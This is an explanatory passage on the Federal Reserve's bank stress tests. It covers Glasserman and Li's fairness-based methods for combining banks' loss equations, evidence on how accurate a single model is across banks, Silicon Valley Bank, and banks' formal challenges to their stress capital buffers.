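Research on algorithmic fairness offers a remedy called demographic parity, which requires a forecast to be statistically independent of group membership. In hiring, this means that men and women receive offers at the same rate. A stress test would meet this requirement only if every bank had the same distribution of projected losses over time.

The most accurate forecast that meets this condition, which its inventors call projection to fairness, takes two steps. The regulator first uses the bank's own equation and finds where the forecast falls in that bank's usual range, for instance at the 80th percentile. It then averages the 80th-percentile forecasts of all the banks and assigns the result to the bank. For the two banks in the example, this amounts to:

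Forecast = 5 + 0.5 × (x − the bank's own average x)

Both banks now have an average forecast of 5 percent, although one loses 2 percent on average and the other 8 percent. The forecast also depends on the bank's identity, because the regulator has to know which average to subtract. If both banks have an x of 4, Bank A's forecast is 6 percent because its loans are worse than usual for that bank, and Bank B's is 4 percent because its loans are better than usual. The same portfolio gets two different forecasts, which violates even the narrow reading, and the bank that would lose more gets the lower forecast.

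Glasserman and Li reject demographic parity for stress tests. Demographic parity makes sense in hiring, where it requires decisions to be independent of race. But a bank chooses its loans, and a regulator who wants to know how risky they are cannot judge them against that bank's usual lending.

They reject a related method, substantive equality of opportunity, for a similar reason. The name comes from political philosophy, where the standard example is an entrance exam that anyone can take but only the rich can afford to prepare for. One remedy adjusts each score for the average of the candidate's group. In a stress test, the regulator would use only the difference between a bank's x and its usual x. In the two-bank example, this gives the same forecasts as demographic parity.

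Such an adjustment could be reasonable if banks were not responsible for their average exposure, or if the government wanted them to have it. Glasserman and Li see a partial parallel in April 2020, when American regulators let banks make certain government-guaranteed pandemic loans to small businesses without needing more capital.

### Estimating the fixed effects and discarding them

Their preferred method is formal equality of opportunity, which they adapt from work by the statisticians Johnson, Foster and Stine. In political philosophy, the term describes a competition that anyone may enter and that judges decide on merit. Here, merit means the features of a bank's loans. Projected losses may differ between banks because those features differ, but a bank's identity must not itself affect the projection.

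The procedure is simple. The regulator runs a regression on all banks' data and includes a bank fixed effect for each bank. It then deletes the fixed effects and uses the rest of the equation for everyone. In the example, the regression finds:

Loss rate = 3 + 0.5x − 2 for Bank A, and 3 + 0.5x + 2 for Bank B

The regulator discards the −2 and the +2, and both banks get 3 + 0.5x.

Both steps are necessary. Leaving the fixed effects out of the estimation would let the slope absorb them, as it does under pooling, and keeping them in the forecasts would give different results to two banks with the same portfolio. The fixed effects must also be centered so that their weighted average is zero, which keeps the average forecast equal to the average loss. A common alternative is to take one bank as the baseline and measure the others against it. With Bank A as the baseline, the regression would give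 1 + 0.5x, plus an extra 4 for Bank B. Deleting the 4 would leave every bank with Bank A's equation, and the forecasts would be two points too low on average.

Including the fixed effects changes where the slope comes from. The regulator no longer compares Bank B's many late loans with Bank A's few. It looks at how each bank's losses change when that bank's x moves above or below its usual level. If banks have different slopes, the method averages them:

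Slope = average of (variance of x × b) ÷ average of (variance of x)

A bank whose loan quality fluctuates more has more influence on this slope, because its history contains more information about the effect of x. The formula does not include the constants or the average levels of x. The result always lies between the lowest and highest of the banks' slopes, so with one feature it has the correct sign if all the banks' slopes have the same sign. If Bank A's slope falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the common slope falls from 0.5 to 0.4, whereas the pooled slope rises.

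A regulator could go further and estimate a separate slope for each bank before averaging, which would give every bank's slope equal weight in this example. Glasserman and Li see no compelling case for doing so, because they think the purpose is to keep differences in the constants from distorting the slopes, not to remove the influence of differences between the slopes.

Most of the Fed's equations for default and recovery are nonlinear, and the method works for these too. The regulator estimates one function for the bank and another for the loan features, adjusts each in turn until both stop changing, and then drops the function for the bank.

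### The cost in accuracy

Pooling minimizes the average squared error among all straight-line forecasts that use only x. Any fairer straight line must therefore do worse by that measure. The table compares the methods in the original example, leaving out the random error that no method can predict:

| Method | Forecast | Bank A (true average 2%) | Bank B (true average 8%) | Average squared error |
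|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate equations | 1 + 0.5x and 5 + 0.5x | 2.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
| Pooling | −0.2 + 1.3x | 2.4% | 7.6% | 0.8 |
| Formal equality of opportunity | 3 + 0.5x | 4.0% | 6.0% | 4 |
| Demographic parity | 5 + 0.5 × (x − own average) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9 |

Formal equality of opportunity has five times the average squared error of pooling. Glasserman and Li prove that no fair method can recover any of this accuracy, because for a straight line that gets the average loss right, any change to the slope that reduces the error must use the loan features to infer the bank's identity. In the example, the average squared error of a line with slope b is 0.8 + 5 × (b − 1.3)². Every slope between 0.5 and 2.1 has a lower error than the true slope of 0.5, but only because banks with more late loans happen to have a higher constant.

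The errors also affect safety. If each bank has $100 billion of loans, formal equality of opportunity overstates Bank A's losses by $2 billion and understates Bank B's by the same amount. The industry as a whole would have roughly the right amount of capital, but the weaker bank would have too little. If the banks' constants were swapped, the method would also rank the banks in the wrong order, projecting 4 percent for Bank A, which loses 6, and 6 percent for Bank B, which loses 4. Demographic parity would forecast 5 percent for each and be wrong by one point instead of two, so its average squared error would be 1 instead of 4.

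Glasserman and Li accept this drawback because they think other parts of bank supervision should deal with bad management and weak controls. International capital standards provide for a separate supervisory review of these matters. Whether the arrangement protects the public depends on how well that review works, because the stress test will not compensate if examiners miss the reason for Bank B's extra losses.

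Pooling's advantage is less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on the banks staying as they were. Suppose Bank A moves into riskier lending and its x rises from 2 to 6. By its own equation, it will lose 4 percent. Pooling projects 7.6 percent, because in the past only Bank B had so many late loans, and formal equality of opportunity projects 6 percent. If Bank B's x falls to 2, it will lose 6 percent, but pooling projects only 2.4 percent and formal equality of opportunity projects 4 percent. A bank's capital requirement also affects what loans it makes. Under pooling, which has a slope of 1.3, a bank that reduces its late loans by one point lowers its projected losses by 1.3 points, although its actual losses fall by only 0.5. Under formal equality of opportunity, which has a slope of 0.5, its projected losses fall by the same amount as its actual losses.

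### Estimates for four types of loan

To test whether these distortions matter in practice, Glasserman and Li collected quarterly data for 2001 to 2021 from the public reports of the 35 largest bank holding companies. For each type of loan, they used only banks with at least 18 years of data, and they combined the earlier records of banks that had since merged. Their loss rate is the value of loans written off, minus later recoveries, divided by the previous quarter's loans. They predicted it from the percentage of loans past due four quarters earlier and, in some cases, an index of seven economic variables from the Fed's stress scenarios. Recessions alone would have given too few observations, so they used every quarter but gave the worst one twice the weight of the best. They also gave more weight to larger loan portfolios.

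The banks differed. For each of the four loan types, tests rejected both the hypothesis that all banks had the same constant and the hypothesis that all had the same slope. The next table shows how much the choice of method changed the slope on past-due loans when they were the only input. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large by chance if the two slopes were equal.

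| Loan type | Pooled slope | Slope under formal equality of opportunity | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 0.782 | 0.833 | −0.050 | 0.009 |
| First mortgages | 0.047 | 0.062 | −0.015 | 0.001 |
| Commercial real estate | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.002 | 0.464 |
| Business loans | 0.208 | 0.219 | −0.011 | 0.040 |

Pooling did not reverse the sign of any slope, and for commercial real estate it made no detectable difference. For the other three loan types, the pooled slope was too low, the opposite of the distortion in the original two-bank example. Banks with more past-due loans tended to have lower fixed effects, so pooling made past-due loans look less harmful than they were. Adding the economic index hardly changed these results.

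The largest relative difference is for mortgages, where the pooled slope is 24 percent lower. Glasserman and Li multiply the gap in slopes, 0.015, by the average bank's past-due rate of 4.01 percent. The result is 0.06 percentage points, or 27 percent of the average mortgage loss rate of 0.22 percent, and they infer a similar difference in the capital needed to cover the losses. This exaggerates the effect on a typical bank, because the constant changes along with the slope. Both lines give the same forecast at the industry average, and they differ by 27 percent of the average loss rate only for a bank whose past-due rate is about four percentage points away from it. Some banks are that far away, including the one with the lowest mortgage past-due rate, which averages 0.7 percent compared with a weighted average of 6.2 percent.

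Glasserman and Li also measure the difference between the two methods' forecasts as a percentage of the bank's actual loss rate. The median difference is 89.5 percent for mortgages, 4.2 percent for commercial real estate and 3.7 percent for business loans. The means are much higher, at 510, 52 and 24 percent, but they are hard to interpret because mortgage losses are close to zero in many quarters, and dividing by a number close to zero turns a tiny difference into a huge percentage. When the regressions allow for curved relationships, the median differences grow to 120.8 percent for mortgages, 14.2 percent for commercial real estate and 9.8 percent for business loans. The median for credit cards in these regressions is 10.4 percent.

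The estimated fixed effects give some idea of what the regulator would discard. In the curved version, JPMorgan Chase's fixed effect for credit cards is three percentage points higher than Wells Fargo's, a large gap when card losses average about 3 percent. Citizens Financial has the highest fixed effect for mortgages but one of the lowest for credit cards. This difference suggests that the fixed effects mainly reflect something specific to a line of business, such as its customers or contract terms, rather than a bank's general culture or the quality of its top management, which should affect all its lending. Glasserman and Li did not try to identify the causes.

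As a check, they ended the data in 2019, before the pandemic, and added each bank's allowance for bad loans as a second measure of risk. They describe the results as similar, and the banks' constants and slopes still differ clearly. But the evidence on mortgages weakens. With allowances included, the difference between the two slopes on past-due loans is 0.011 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31).

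The Fed excludes bank identity from its loan-loss projections but uses bank fixed effects to project revenue. Glasserman and Li examined trading revenue as a share of trading assets and found that leaving out the fixed effects raised the estimated influence of the previous quarter's revenue from 0.47 to 0.59. Some banks always earn more from trading than others, and a pooled regression attributes part of this permanent difference to the previous quarter's revenue. Under formal equality of opportunity, the Fed would use the lower estimate but replace each bank's fixed effect with the average one. It instead keeps each bank's own fixed effect in its forecasts, so a bank's identity can affect its capital requirement through revenue.

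### What the analysis assumes

The estimates are weak evidence of how large the distortion is in the Fed's models. Glasserman and Li had only one or two measures of risk for each type of loan, while the Fed has detailed data on individual loans. They also could not inspect the Fed's equations, which had not yet been published. Better data could reduce the distortion, because additional loan features would explain some of what now appears as a fixed effect. But it could also increase the distortion, because those features would make each bank's portfolio easier to recognize and could serve as proxies for the bank's identity in a pooled regression.

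The theory also assumes that each bank's equation is correct, and that whatever it leaves out is uncorrelated, within that bank, with the features it includes. Under this assumption, the slopes from formal equality of opportunity stay the same when a relevant feature is missing, while the pooled slopes generally do not. The assumption could fail if, for example, a bank relaxes its checks on borrowers' incomes during a boom while its reported credit scores improve. Better scores would then appear to reduce losses less than they do, and a fixed effect would not correct this, because the bank's behavior changed over time.

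In their 2022 draft, Glasserman and Li listed the premises behind their recommendation, including that bank identity is not a legitimate basis for forecasting losses and that the Fed's models omit no obviously relevant feature of the loans. The case for discarding fixed effects depends heavily on the second premise. The regression produces the same fixed effect whether Bank B's extra four points of losses come from poor management or from loan terms that the Fed does not record. The Fed's policy gives a reason to leave losses caused by poor management out of the stress test. But if the cause is unrecorded loan terms, two portfolios that look the same in the data actually differ, and the Fed would be discarding information about the loans themselves.

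Most of the banks' objections concern omitted features of this kind, which Glasserman and Li deliberately set aside. They take the list of inputs as given and ask how to combine the banks' equations fairly. Their method would also be of limited help once the Fed agreed to add an input, because it estimates each slope from changes over time within banks. If only one bank shares its credit card losses with a retailer, and the terms of the agreement have never changed, no regression can separate the agreement's effect from the bank's fixed effect. The regulator would then discard both, unless it estimated the agreement's value another way, for instance from the contract.

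## How accurate a single model is across different banks

In 2026, the Fed projected that Synchrony would lose 20.7 percent of its loans in a recession with 10 percent unemployment. Nobody can check that projection unless a similar recession happens. The only recession since the annual tests began was the brief one of 2020, when government payments kept many borrowers from defaulting. Even a severe recession would not show conclusively whether the projection was right, because the Fed assumes that balance sheets stay constant, while real banks would shrink or change their lending.

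Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks. In a backtest, they estimate a model on data up to a past date, give it the actual path of the economy after that date, and compare its forecasts with the banks' actual losses. They also compare the Fed's projections with the banks' company-run stress tests, and examine how share prices move when the Fed publishes its results and how the tested banks perform afterwards. Share prices are weak evidence of accuracy because investors may react as strongly to a wrong result as to a right one, since either can change how much a bank may pay in dividends. Later performance in good years is also weak evidence of whether the Fed accurately projected losses in a downturn.

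The Fed validates its own supervisory models, but outsiders have seen little of that work. The Bank Policy Institute (2026), which lobbies for large banks, and five other associations asked the Fed in a comment letter to publish its validation and backtesting material. Most published studies use simpler models that economists built from public data.

### Backtests on the 2007–09 crisis

Covas, Rump and Zakrajšek (2013), in *Stress-Testing U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, used quarterly data on 15 large banks from 1997 to 2011. They excluded custody banks and banks that lend almost entirely through credit cards, because those businesses work so differently. They wrote equations for eight kinds of loan losses and six kinds of revenue and expense, estimated them on data through 2004, and forecast the following quarters. They added one more quarter of data, re-estimated the equations, and repeated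 this to the end of 2011. They used the true values of unemployment, house prices and the other economic variables in the forecasts, so a wrong scenario could not explain a bad forecast.

They compared two versions of the equations. In the linear version, a rise in losses always fades at the same speed. In the other version, a quantile regression, the effect of a bad surprise can fade more slowly than that of a good one. Actual loan losses at the 15 banks peaked at an annual rate of 4.5 percent in early 2010. One quarter ahead, the linear version had put the probability of losses that high at less than 1 percent, while the quantile version had put it at about 10 percent. Four quarters ahead, the quantile version still put it at about 6 percent, and the linear version's forecasts were well below the actual peak. Both versions tended to underestimate losses during the crisis.

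This is good evidence that linear models fail when losses cause further losses, but not evidence against a common model. Both versions apply the same slopes to every bank and give each bank a fixed effect. The backtest also adds the 15 banks together, so errors at individual banks can cancel out. The study did not test the Fed's supervisory models, most of which are nonlinear and use data on individual loans.

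Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, came closer to testing the single-model approach itself. In *Stress testing and the representative bank model* (2019), he calibrated the same statistical method to a representative bank and, separately, to each bank's own history, so any difference between the forecasts had to come from the data. The two sets of forecasts differed dramatically under the same scenario. His working paper *Policy uncertainty, financial stability, and stress testing* (2019) compared them with actual outcomes in the first three years of the crisis and found that the representative model's forecasts were far off. These results show that banks differ and that a common model can be badly wrong about them. But his model resembles a simple one that the Fed built on bank totals, not the set of supervisory models that determines capital requirements.

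That simple model performed better as a warning for the whole industry. In *The Capital and Loss Assessment under Stress Scenarios (CLASS) Model*, Hirtle, Kovner and colleagues calculated, for different dates, how far banks' capital would have fallen short of a target under the same stress scenario. The gap began to grow four years before the crisis and peaked at the end of 2008. However, they built the model after the crisis, so they knew what it needed to find. An industry total can also be about right when the results for individual banks are wrong, so it is little help to a regulator who has to set a requirement for each bank.

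Other work by Kupiec shows how much results depend on the choice of model. He ran six standard models on 14 banks, according to a summary by the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks. Depending on the model, between zero and six banks ran short of capital, and the shortfall ranged from nothing to more than $900 billion. This shows only that the models give different results. The Forum warns against assuming that results from the Fed's models, which use much more detailed data, would vary as much.

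*On the accuracy of alternative approaches for calibrating bank stress test models* (2018), also by Kupiec, suggests that it is hard for a regulator to choose the best of such models before a crisis. A single equation, estimated with a method that drops weak predictors, forecast by far the best. But the large differences in forecasting accuracy could not be seen from how well the models fit the data used to estimate them.

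Events in 2020 offered a check on the Fed's projections. *The Fed's stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change*, by two banking industry advocates, notes that the global market shock in that year's test resembled what markets did in March. Covas (2024), in *Stress Testing*, his testimony to Congress as the Bank Policy Institute's head of research, says that the large banks earned substantial trading income in the first three quarters of 2020, because clients trade more when markets are volatile. The Fed's equation for trading revenue projects the opposite. Covas attributes this to the data, which mix client fees with gains and losses on the banks' own holdings, and to the mortgage losses of 2008, which came from products that banks now hold much less of.

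This is more direct evidence that a supervisory model is inaccurate, though it comes from the banks' side. The test is also imperfect, because the Fed intervened on a huge scale in March 2020 and markets recovered within weeks, whereas the market shock represents a crisis in which banks cannot sell or hedge their positions for months.

### The trade-off between bias and variance

If banks differ this much, it may seem obvious that each should have its own model. But a bank has been through few severe recessions, and an estimate based on two of them may mostly reflect accidents. Statisticians divide the expected error of an estimate into two parts:

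Expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error the regulator would get if it repeated the estimate many times with new data. Variance measures how much those estimates would differ from each other. A common model is biased for any bank that differs from the average, but it has low variance because it uses many banks' data. A model estimated on one bank's data can avoid this bias but has high variance.

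Suppose a regulator wants to estimate one bank's expected loss rate in a severe recession, and has records for 30 banks in two such recessions. In any one recession, a bank's loss rate varies around its expected rate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or a variance of 4. The average of the bank's own two observations has no bias and a variance of 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The average of all 60 observations has a variance of 4 ÷ 60 = 0.07, but its bias equals the difference between the bank's expected rate and the industry average. The table shows the expected squared error of each estimate and of their midpoint.

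| Bank's distance from industry average | Industry estimate | Bank's own estimate | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| 1 point | 1.07 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 points | 4.07 | 2.00 | 1.55 |

A bank one point away from the average is right that the industry estimate does not fit it, but the bank's own estimate would be worse until after four severe recessions. The industry estimate is much worse for a bank two points away.

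The example overstates the accuracy of the industry estimate because it assumes that shocks at different banks are unrelated. Kishor and Ma (2017), in *Dynamic Comovement among Banks*, found that a common factor accounted for the largest share of the variation in banks' returns and loan losses during the financial crisis. Data from thirty banks in one crisis therefore provide much less information than thirty independent cases would. If half of the variance in the example comes from shocks that hit all banks at once, the industry estimate's squared error for a bank one point from the average rises from 1.07 to 2.03, and its advantage disappears.

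Kapinos and Mitnik (2015), in *A Top-down Approach to Stress-testing Banks*, found the same trade-off in real data. They studied 156 banks that had at least $10 billion of assets at some point between 2000 and 2013, and modeled revenue and loan losses as responses to an index of economic conditions. They compared three versions: one response for all banks, a separate response for each bank, and a shared response within groups of banks with similar balance sheets. On a criterion that rewards a close fit but penalizes each additional parameter, the version with separate responses scored by far the worst. Some of those responses had the wrong sign, which implied that the bank would do better in a crisis.

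Grouping banks did about as well as using a single response for all of them. Four groups scored slightly better for loan losses, and two groups scored slightly worse for revenue. But grouping had a large effect on the banks' estimated combined capital shortfall. For the 2008 crisis, it raised the shortfall by about $40 billion, or 10 to 30 percent depending on the capital target. At the middle of three capital targets, it raised the shortfall by about 40 percent for the Fed's severe 2013 scenario and about 20 percent for the 2014 one.

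Kapinos and Mitnik provide evidence that banks respond differently to the economy, since most of the groups' responses to the index differed significantly. They do not show that the higher shortfalls are more accurate. Their figures for 2008 come from equations fitted to data that include the crisis. They note that the figures are in line with the roughly $245 billion that the government put into banks, but that sum does not measure what the banks needed. Their criterion also measures fit to past data, and that kind of statistic failed to identify the best forecasting model in Kupiec's study.

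Common and bank-specific models both depend on the link between banks' performance and the economic variables in stress scenarios. In *Statistical Challenges of Stress Test Financial Stability Assessments*, Kupiec (2020) found that this link is weak at best in American data. Kupiec therefore added a new variable that measures the performance of the banking system as a whole, and used statistical methods that reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns in the data.

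The trade-off also applies to a common model with more categories. In its 2026 letter, the Bank Policy Institute asked the Fed to divide loans more finely by product, collateral, rating and industry. Finer categories still treat banks equally and can reduce bias, but each category has fewer past defaults from which to estimate a loss rate.

### The banks' own projections

Covas reports that the Fed has consistently projected higher loan losses than large banks have in their own stress tests, for every type of loan except credit cards. He suspects that the Fed overestimates the loss given default. Credit cards would be an exception because banks recover almost nothing when a card holder defaults, so the loss given default is close to 100 percent and the two estimates have little room to differ. Covas also suggests that the Fed's loss models are less accurate because they leave out bank-specific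 effects.

The same pattern would appear if the Fed were right and the banks were too optimistic about what they would recover. A company-run stress test does not set the bank's stress capital buffer, but a low projection reassures investors and helps the bank argue that the Fed's number is too high. Some of the gap is also intentional, because the Fed follows a principle of conservatism. Leaving out bank-specific effects is unlikely to explain a gap that always has the same direction, because it should make the Fed's projections too high for some banks and too low for others.

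Banks' results also depend heavily on judgment. Gil (2025) estimates in *Building Consensus on Stress Testing* that as many as 40 percent of the thousand or so equations in a typical large bank's stress test may need manual adjustment, because ordinary regressions give unrealistic results under stress. Each adjustment gives the bank an opportunity to choose a more favorable result. Gil's company sells tools for this work, so the 40 percent estimate may be high.

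Researchers can study this more directly in the European Union, where the official stress test uses banks' own models. *Modeling Your Stress Away*, by Niepmann and Stebunovs, divides the change in projected credit losses between two tests into the effects of changes in the loans, the scenario and the banks' models. This is useful because a fall in projected losses that comes only from a new model doesn't show that the loans have become safer.

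Three American studies, by Agarwal and co-authors, by Bassett and Berrospide, and by Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, compare the Fed's results with results from the banks' models. Glasserman and Li cite these comparisons as a sign that the supervisory models are more accurate for some banks than for others. That is possible, but the comparisons show only that the two models' results differ. A wider gap at one bank than at another could mean that the supervisory model fits the first bank badly, or that the first bank is more optimistic about itself.

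A second model is still worth having. The Systemic Risk Centre recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own. When the two models' projections differ widely, an examiner knows which loans to look at, and the loan files may then show which projection is closer to the truth.

### Silicon Valley Bank and errors in the scenario

A projection can also be useless because the regulator tested for the wrong event. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value, and depositors withdrew their money. Such a loss is easy to calculate. A $100 ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth $100 when the market rate is 1.5 percent, but about $83 when it is 3.5 percent.

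The supervisory stress test did not cover Silicon Valley Bank, so the bank's failure does not prove any of the Fed's projections wrong. Feldberg, a former Fed analyst now at Yale, recalls in the testimony *Stress Testing* (2024) that the Fed had greatly reduced the number of banks in the test after 2018. Some critics have argued that the test should have included Silicon Valley Bank.

But the scenario would probably have missed the danger. The Fed's main scenarios describe a deep recession, in which interest rates normally fall. Long-term bonds gain value when long-term rates fall, so even a perfect supervisory model would have shown no danger in them in such a scenario. Covas complains that rates dropped steeply in the 2024 scenario, a year after the failure, and they fell again in the 2025 and 2026 scenarios. Covas also quotes an academic who had served on the council that advises the Fed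 on model validation and recalled that interest-rate risk and the risk of a run never came up in its discussions. The Fed first added exploratory scenarios in 2024, but they do not affect capital requirements.

A scenario with rising rates might not have been enough to expose Silicon Valley Bank's weakness. Covas, cited by Feldberg, found that higher rates would also have raised the bank's projected interest income, offsetting part of the fall in its bonds' value. Feldberg says Covas may have been arguing in his employers' interest, but agrees with him, and notes that in 2020 the International Monetary Fund also doubted that stress tests were the best tool for interest-rate risk. In that case, the fault would lie with the model rather than the scenario. The Fed's projections hold balance sheets constant, so they don't include depositor runs. They also leave out unrealized bond losses at some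 banks, mainly smaller ones.

An accurate projection of the regulatory capital ratio may still fail to predict which banks collapse. Kapinos and Mitnik found that the banks that failed or were taken over around 2008 had, on average, a leverage ratio of 7 percent and a total capital ratio of 12 percent in their last quarter, above the "well capitalized" thresholds of 5 and 10 percent.

A much simpler test would have flagged Silicon Valley Bank. Its annual reports disclosed that a two-point rise in interest rates would reduce the economic value of its equity, which counts bonds at their market value, by 22 percent as of 2020 and 35 percent as of 2021. An international standard, which American regulators never adopted, singles out banks that would lose more than 15 percent of their tier 1 capital in a rate shock. The bank's figures are percentages of equity rather than tier 1 capital, but Feldberg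 has no doubt the bank would have failed the standard.

### Changes from year to year

Banks often cite the volatility of their results as evidence that the supervisory models are inaccurate. Covas gives the example of an unnamed large domestic bank whose stress capital buffer fell from 5.6 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2021, then rose to 3.1 percent in 2022 and 4.8 percent in 2023. The buffer of one foreign bank's American subsidiary fell from 7.8 percent in 2020 to 4.5 percent in 2021, and was 9.8 percent in 2023. These figures probably understate how much the underlying results moved, since no buffer can fall below 2.5 percent.

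A bank's buffer can change without any error, because the bank made riskier loans or the Fed wrote a harsher scenario. Changes that come from the supervisory models themselves are more troubling. In 2023, the Fed changed its revenue models for the American subsidiaries of foreign banks, and the buffer of a second subsidiary rose by 4.3 points that year. Covas can't tell whether the new models were the main reason. If they were, the subsidiary's requirement was wrong by several points either before the change or after it.

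Covas has better evidence on expenses. The Fed's huge bond purchases during the pandemic left banks with much larger deposits at the Fed. These deposits cost almost nothing to manage, but the Fed's equations project noninterest expenses as a share of total assets. If a bank's expenses are 2.5 percent of its assets, another $100 billion of such deposits adds $2.5 billion a year to its projected expenses and almost nothing to its actual ones. Covas and his colleagues built equations similar to the Fed's and found that they overstated expenses for most of the nine-quarter period after the pandemic began. Covas and his colleagues are an interested party, and they tested an imitation of the Fed's equations. But the error follows from the form of the equation, and it would be largest at the banks that gained the most deposits at the Fed.

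Covas's complaint about operational losses, meaning losses from fraud, lawsuits and system failures, is less convincing. In the 2023 test, the Fed projected $185 billion of them, about a quarter of all projected losses. Covas objects that these projections had grown since the pandemic while banks' actual operational losses had not. But the actual losses come from years without a severe recession, so they are a poor check on what banks would lose in one.

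Stable results can also be wrong, as they would be if a regulator gave every bank the same buffer forever. Feldberg thinks the tests have become too predictable, and Tarullo (2024), a former Fed governor, says they have become more routine. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their regulator's unchanging stress test for years before they failed in 2008. From 2028, the Fed will average results over two years. This will reduce the effect of a single unusual year, but it will not correct an equation that overstates a bank's expenses every year.

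## How banks have challenged the model, and what the Federal Reserve changed

A bank that thinks the Fed has overstated its losses or expenses can ask the Fed to reconsider its stress capital buffer. The Fed created this procedure in *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020), the rule that introduced the buffer. Only two banks have won a lower buffer this way, Goldman Sachs in 2024 and Morgan Stanley in 2025. The industry achieved more by challenging how the Fed adopts its supervisory models. Its trade associations sued in December 2024, and the Fed has since published the models and promised to take public comments before making material changes to them.

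### The reconsideration procedure

The Fed normally tells each bank its preliminary buffer by the end of June. A bank that objects has 15 days to explain in detail why the figure is wrong, and the Fed's board should then rule within 30 days. The ruling can take longer, as it did in the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration* (2024), addressed to Goldman Sachs, and its *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley's preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025). Both banks asked the board to take more time.

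| Step | Usual deadline | Goldman Sachs, 2024 | Morgan Stanley, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed announces preliminary buffer | June 30 | June 26 | June 27 |
| Bank requests reconsideration | 15 days after the notice | July 11 | July 14 |
| Fed decides | 30 days after the request | August 23 | September 26, corrected September 30 |
| Buffer takes effect | October 1 | October 1 | October 1 |

Fed experts who do not build or run the supervisory models examine the bank's arguments, and the board decides. The experts check whether the results contain errors, whether the Fed treated the bank's data appropriately, and whether each model worked as intended within the Fed's published policies. This last standard is narrower than accuracy, because a model that the Fed designed to ignore banks' internal controls will misjudge some banks even when it works as intended. The experts are independent of the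 modelers but not of the Fed, whose board also sets the buffer that the bank is challenging.

A bank can ask for an informal hearing, but the Federal Reserve Board decides whether to hold one. The Board denied hearings to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley because its staff had already met with them and it saw no disputed facts to settle.

The banks' requests are confidential. The Fed publishes its replies but blacks out sensitive details, including most of the dollar amounts in the Morgan Stanley letter and one of the bank's 14 arguments. Outsiders can read most of the Fed's reasons but cannot tell how much each argument was worth in dollars.

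### The five requests of 2020

In the first year of the procedure, BMO Financial, Capital One, Citizens, Goldman Sachs and Regions asked for lower buffers. The Federal Reserve (2020) affirmed all five results on August 10.

The Fed projected that Goldman Sachs would lose 25.9 percent of its mortgage loans, almost ten times the next worst result, according to The Irish Times' *Why the Fed thinks Goldman is America's riskiest bank*. The bank objected that the supervisory model left out information about the loans' credit quality. A result so far from other banks' results is a good reason to check the inputs, but it does not prove an error, because Goldman Sachs may have made unusually risky loans.

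Regions Financial complained that the Fed had overlooked its hedges against changes in interest rates. A bank that has lent $10 billion at rates that move with the market earns $140 million a year less if rates drop by 1.4 percentage points, but a contract that pays it the difference makes up for the loss. Regions said that its hedging program had taken effect in 2020 and would protect its revenue. An equation that relies on past revenue would not reflect the benefit of such a new program.

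Citizens Financial Group (2020) made the most detailed public case. It projected that it would lose 4.2 percent of its loans in the Fed's scenario, while the Fed projected 5.6 percent. It attributed the gap to loan characteristics and loss-sharing agreements that the Fed had not fully considered. Citizens also objected to the use of revenue data from the financial crisis, when a foreign bank owned it and it was not eligible for the government's rescue money. Its parent's troubles had forced it to shrink, and its revenue had collapsed. The Fed had begun to give more weight to recent data, but it was phasing in the change over two years.

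This argument about ownership is stronger than the comparison of loss rates because it gives a specific reason why the past was a poor guide to the bank's future, while a bank's own projection may be optimistic. Citizens also pointed out that its revenue before provisions in early 2020, if sustained for nine quarters, would total 3.5 percent of assets, against the Fed's projection of 2.3 percent. But a single quarter at the start of a recession is weak evidence of what will happen in the next eight.

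The Fed gave all five banks similar answers. Glasserman and Li report that it told Goldman Sachs the Fed would follow its published principles, including "the principle of creating industry-level models." That answer leaves open whether the missing information mattered, because the Fed can add a loan feature to an industry-level model.

However, the Fed does not use additional data from one bank unless it can collect comparable data from every bank with a material exposure of the same kind. It therefore could not lower Citizens' projected losses based on contracts that only Citizens had supplied. The bank's chief financial officer was disappointed but believed that the Fed had "registered our points" (Citizens Financial Group, 2020).

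On September 4, less than four weeks after the rejections, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that it had miscalculated the loss rates on certain public welfare investments and overstated the losses of five banks. The correction lowered Goldman Sachs's total CET1 requirement from 13.7 to 13.6 percent and Morgan Stanley's from 13.4 to 13.2 percent. The reviewers had checked and affirmed Goldman Sachs's results in August, and Morgan Stanley had not asked for reconsideration. Banks could not see the calculations, so they could not point out the mistake.

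By the summer of 2024, eight banks had tried and failed to change their results, according to Banking Dive, a trade publication. None had asked for a change in 2023, according to RegReport's *No change in large bank capital requirements, Fed announces* (2023). That year, the Fed corrected the published results of Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon after finding errors in the two banks' submissions, but their buffers stayed the same.

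### Goldman Sachs in 2024

In June 2024, the Fed gave Goldman Sachs a preliminary buffer of 6.4 percent. The bank's chief executive, David Solomon, objected that the increase did not seem to reflect changes in its business (Goldman Sachs, 2024). The bank's formal challenge was narrower, and two of its four arguments concerned one-time costs. Goldman Sachs had sold GreenSky, a lending platform, and recorded a loss on the goodwill and other intangible assets involved. It had also written down investment entities whose accounts it combines with its own.

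The Fed projects expenses partly from a bank's recent record, so a one-time cost can raise projected expenses throughout the test's hypothetical recession. Suppose a bank normally spends $8 billion a quarter and takes a single charge of $1 billion. If a regulator projects expenses from the average of the last four quarters, including the one with the charge, it will project $8.25 billion a quarter and overstate expenses by $2.25 billion over nine quarters.

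The Fed agreed that neither cost was likely to recur and adjusted the input data for both. This reduced the buffer to 6.2 percent. The bank had to hold $200 million less capital for each $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

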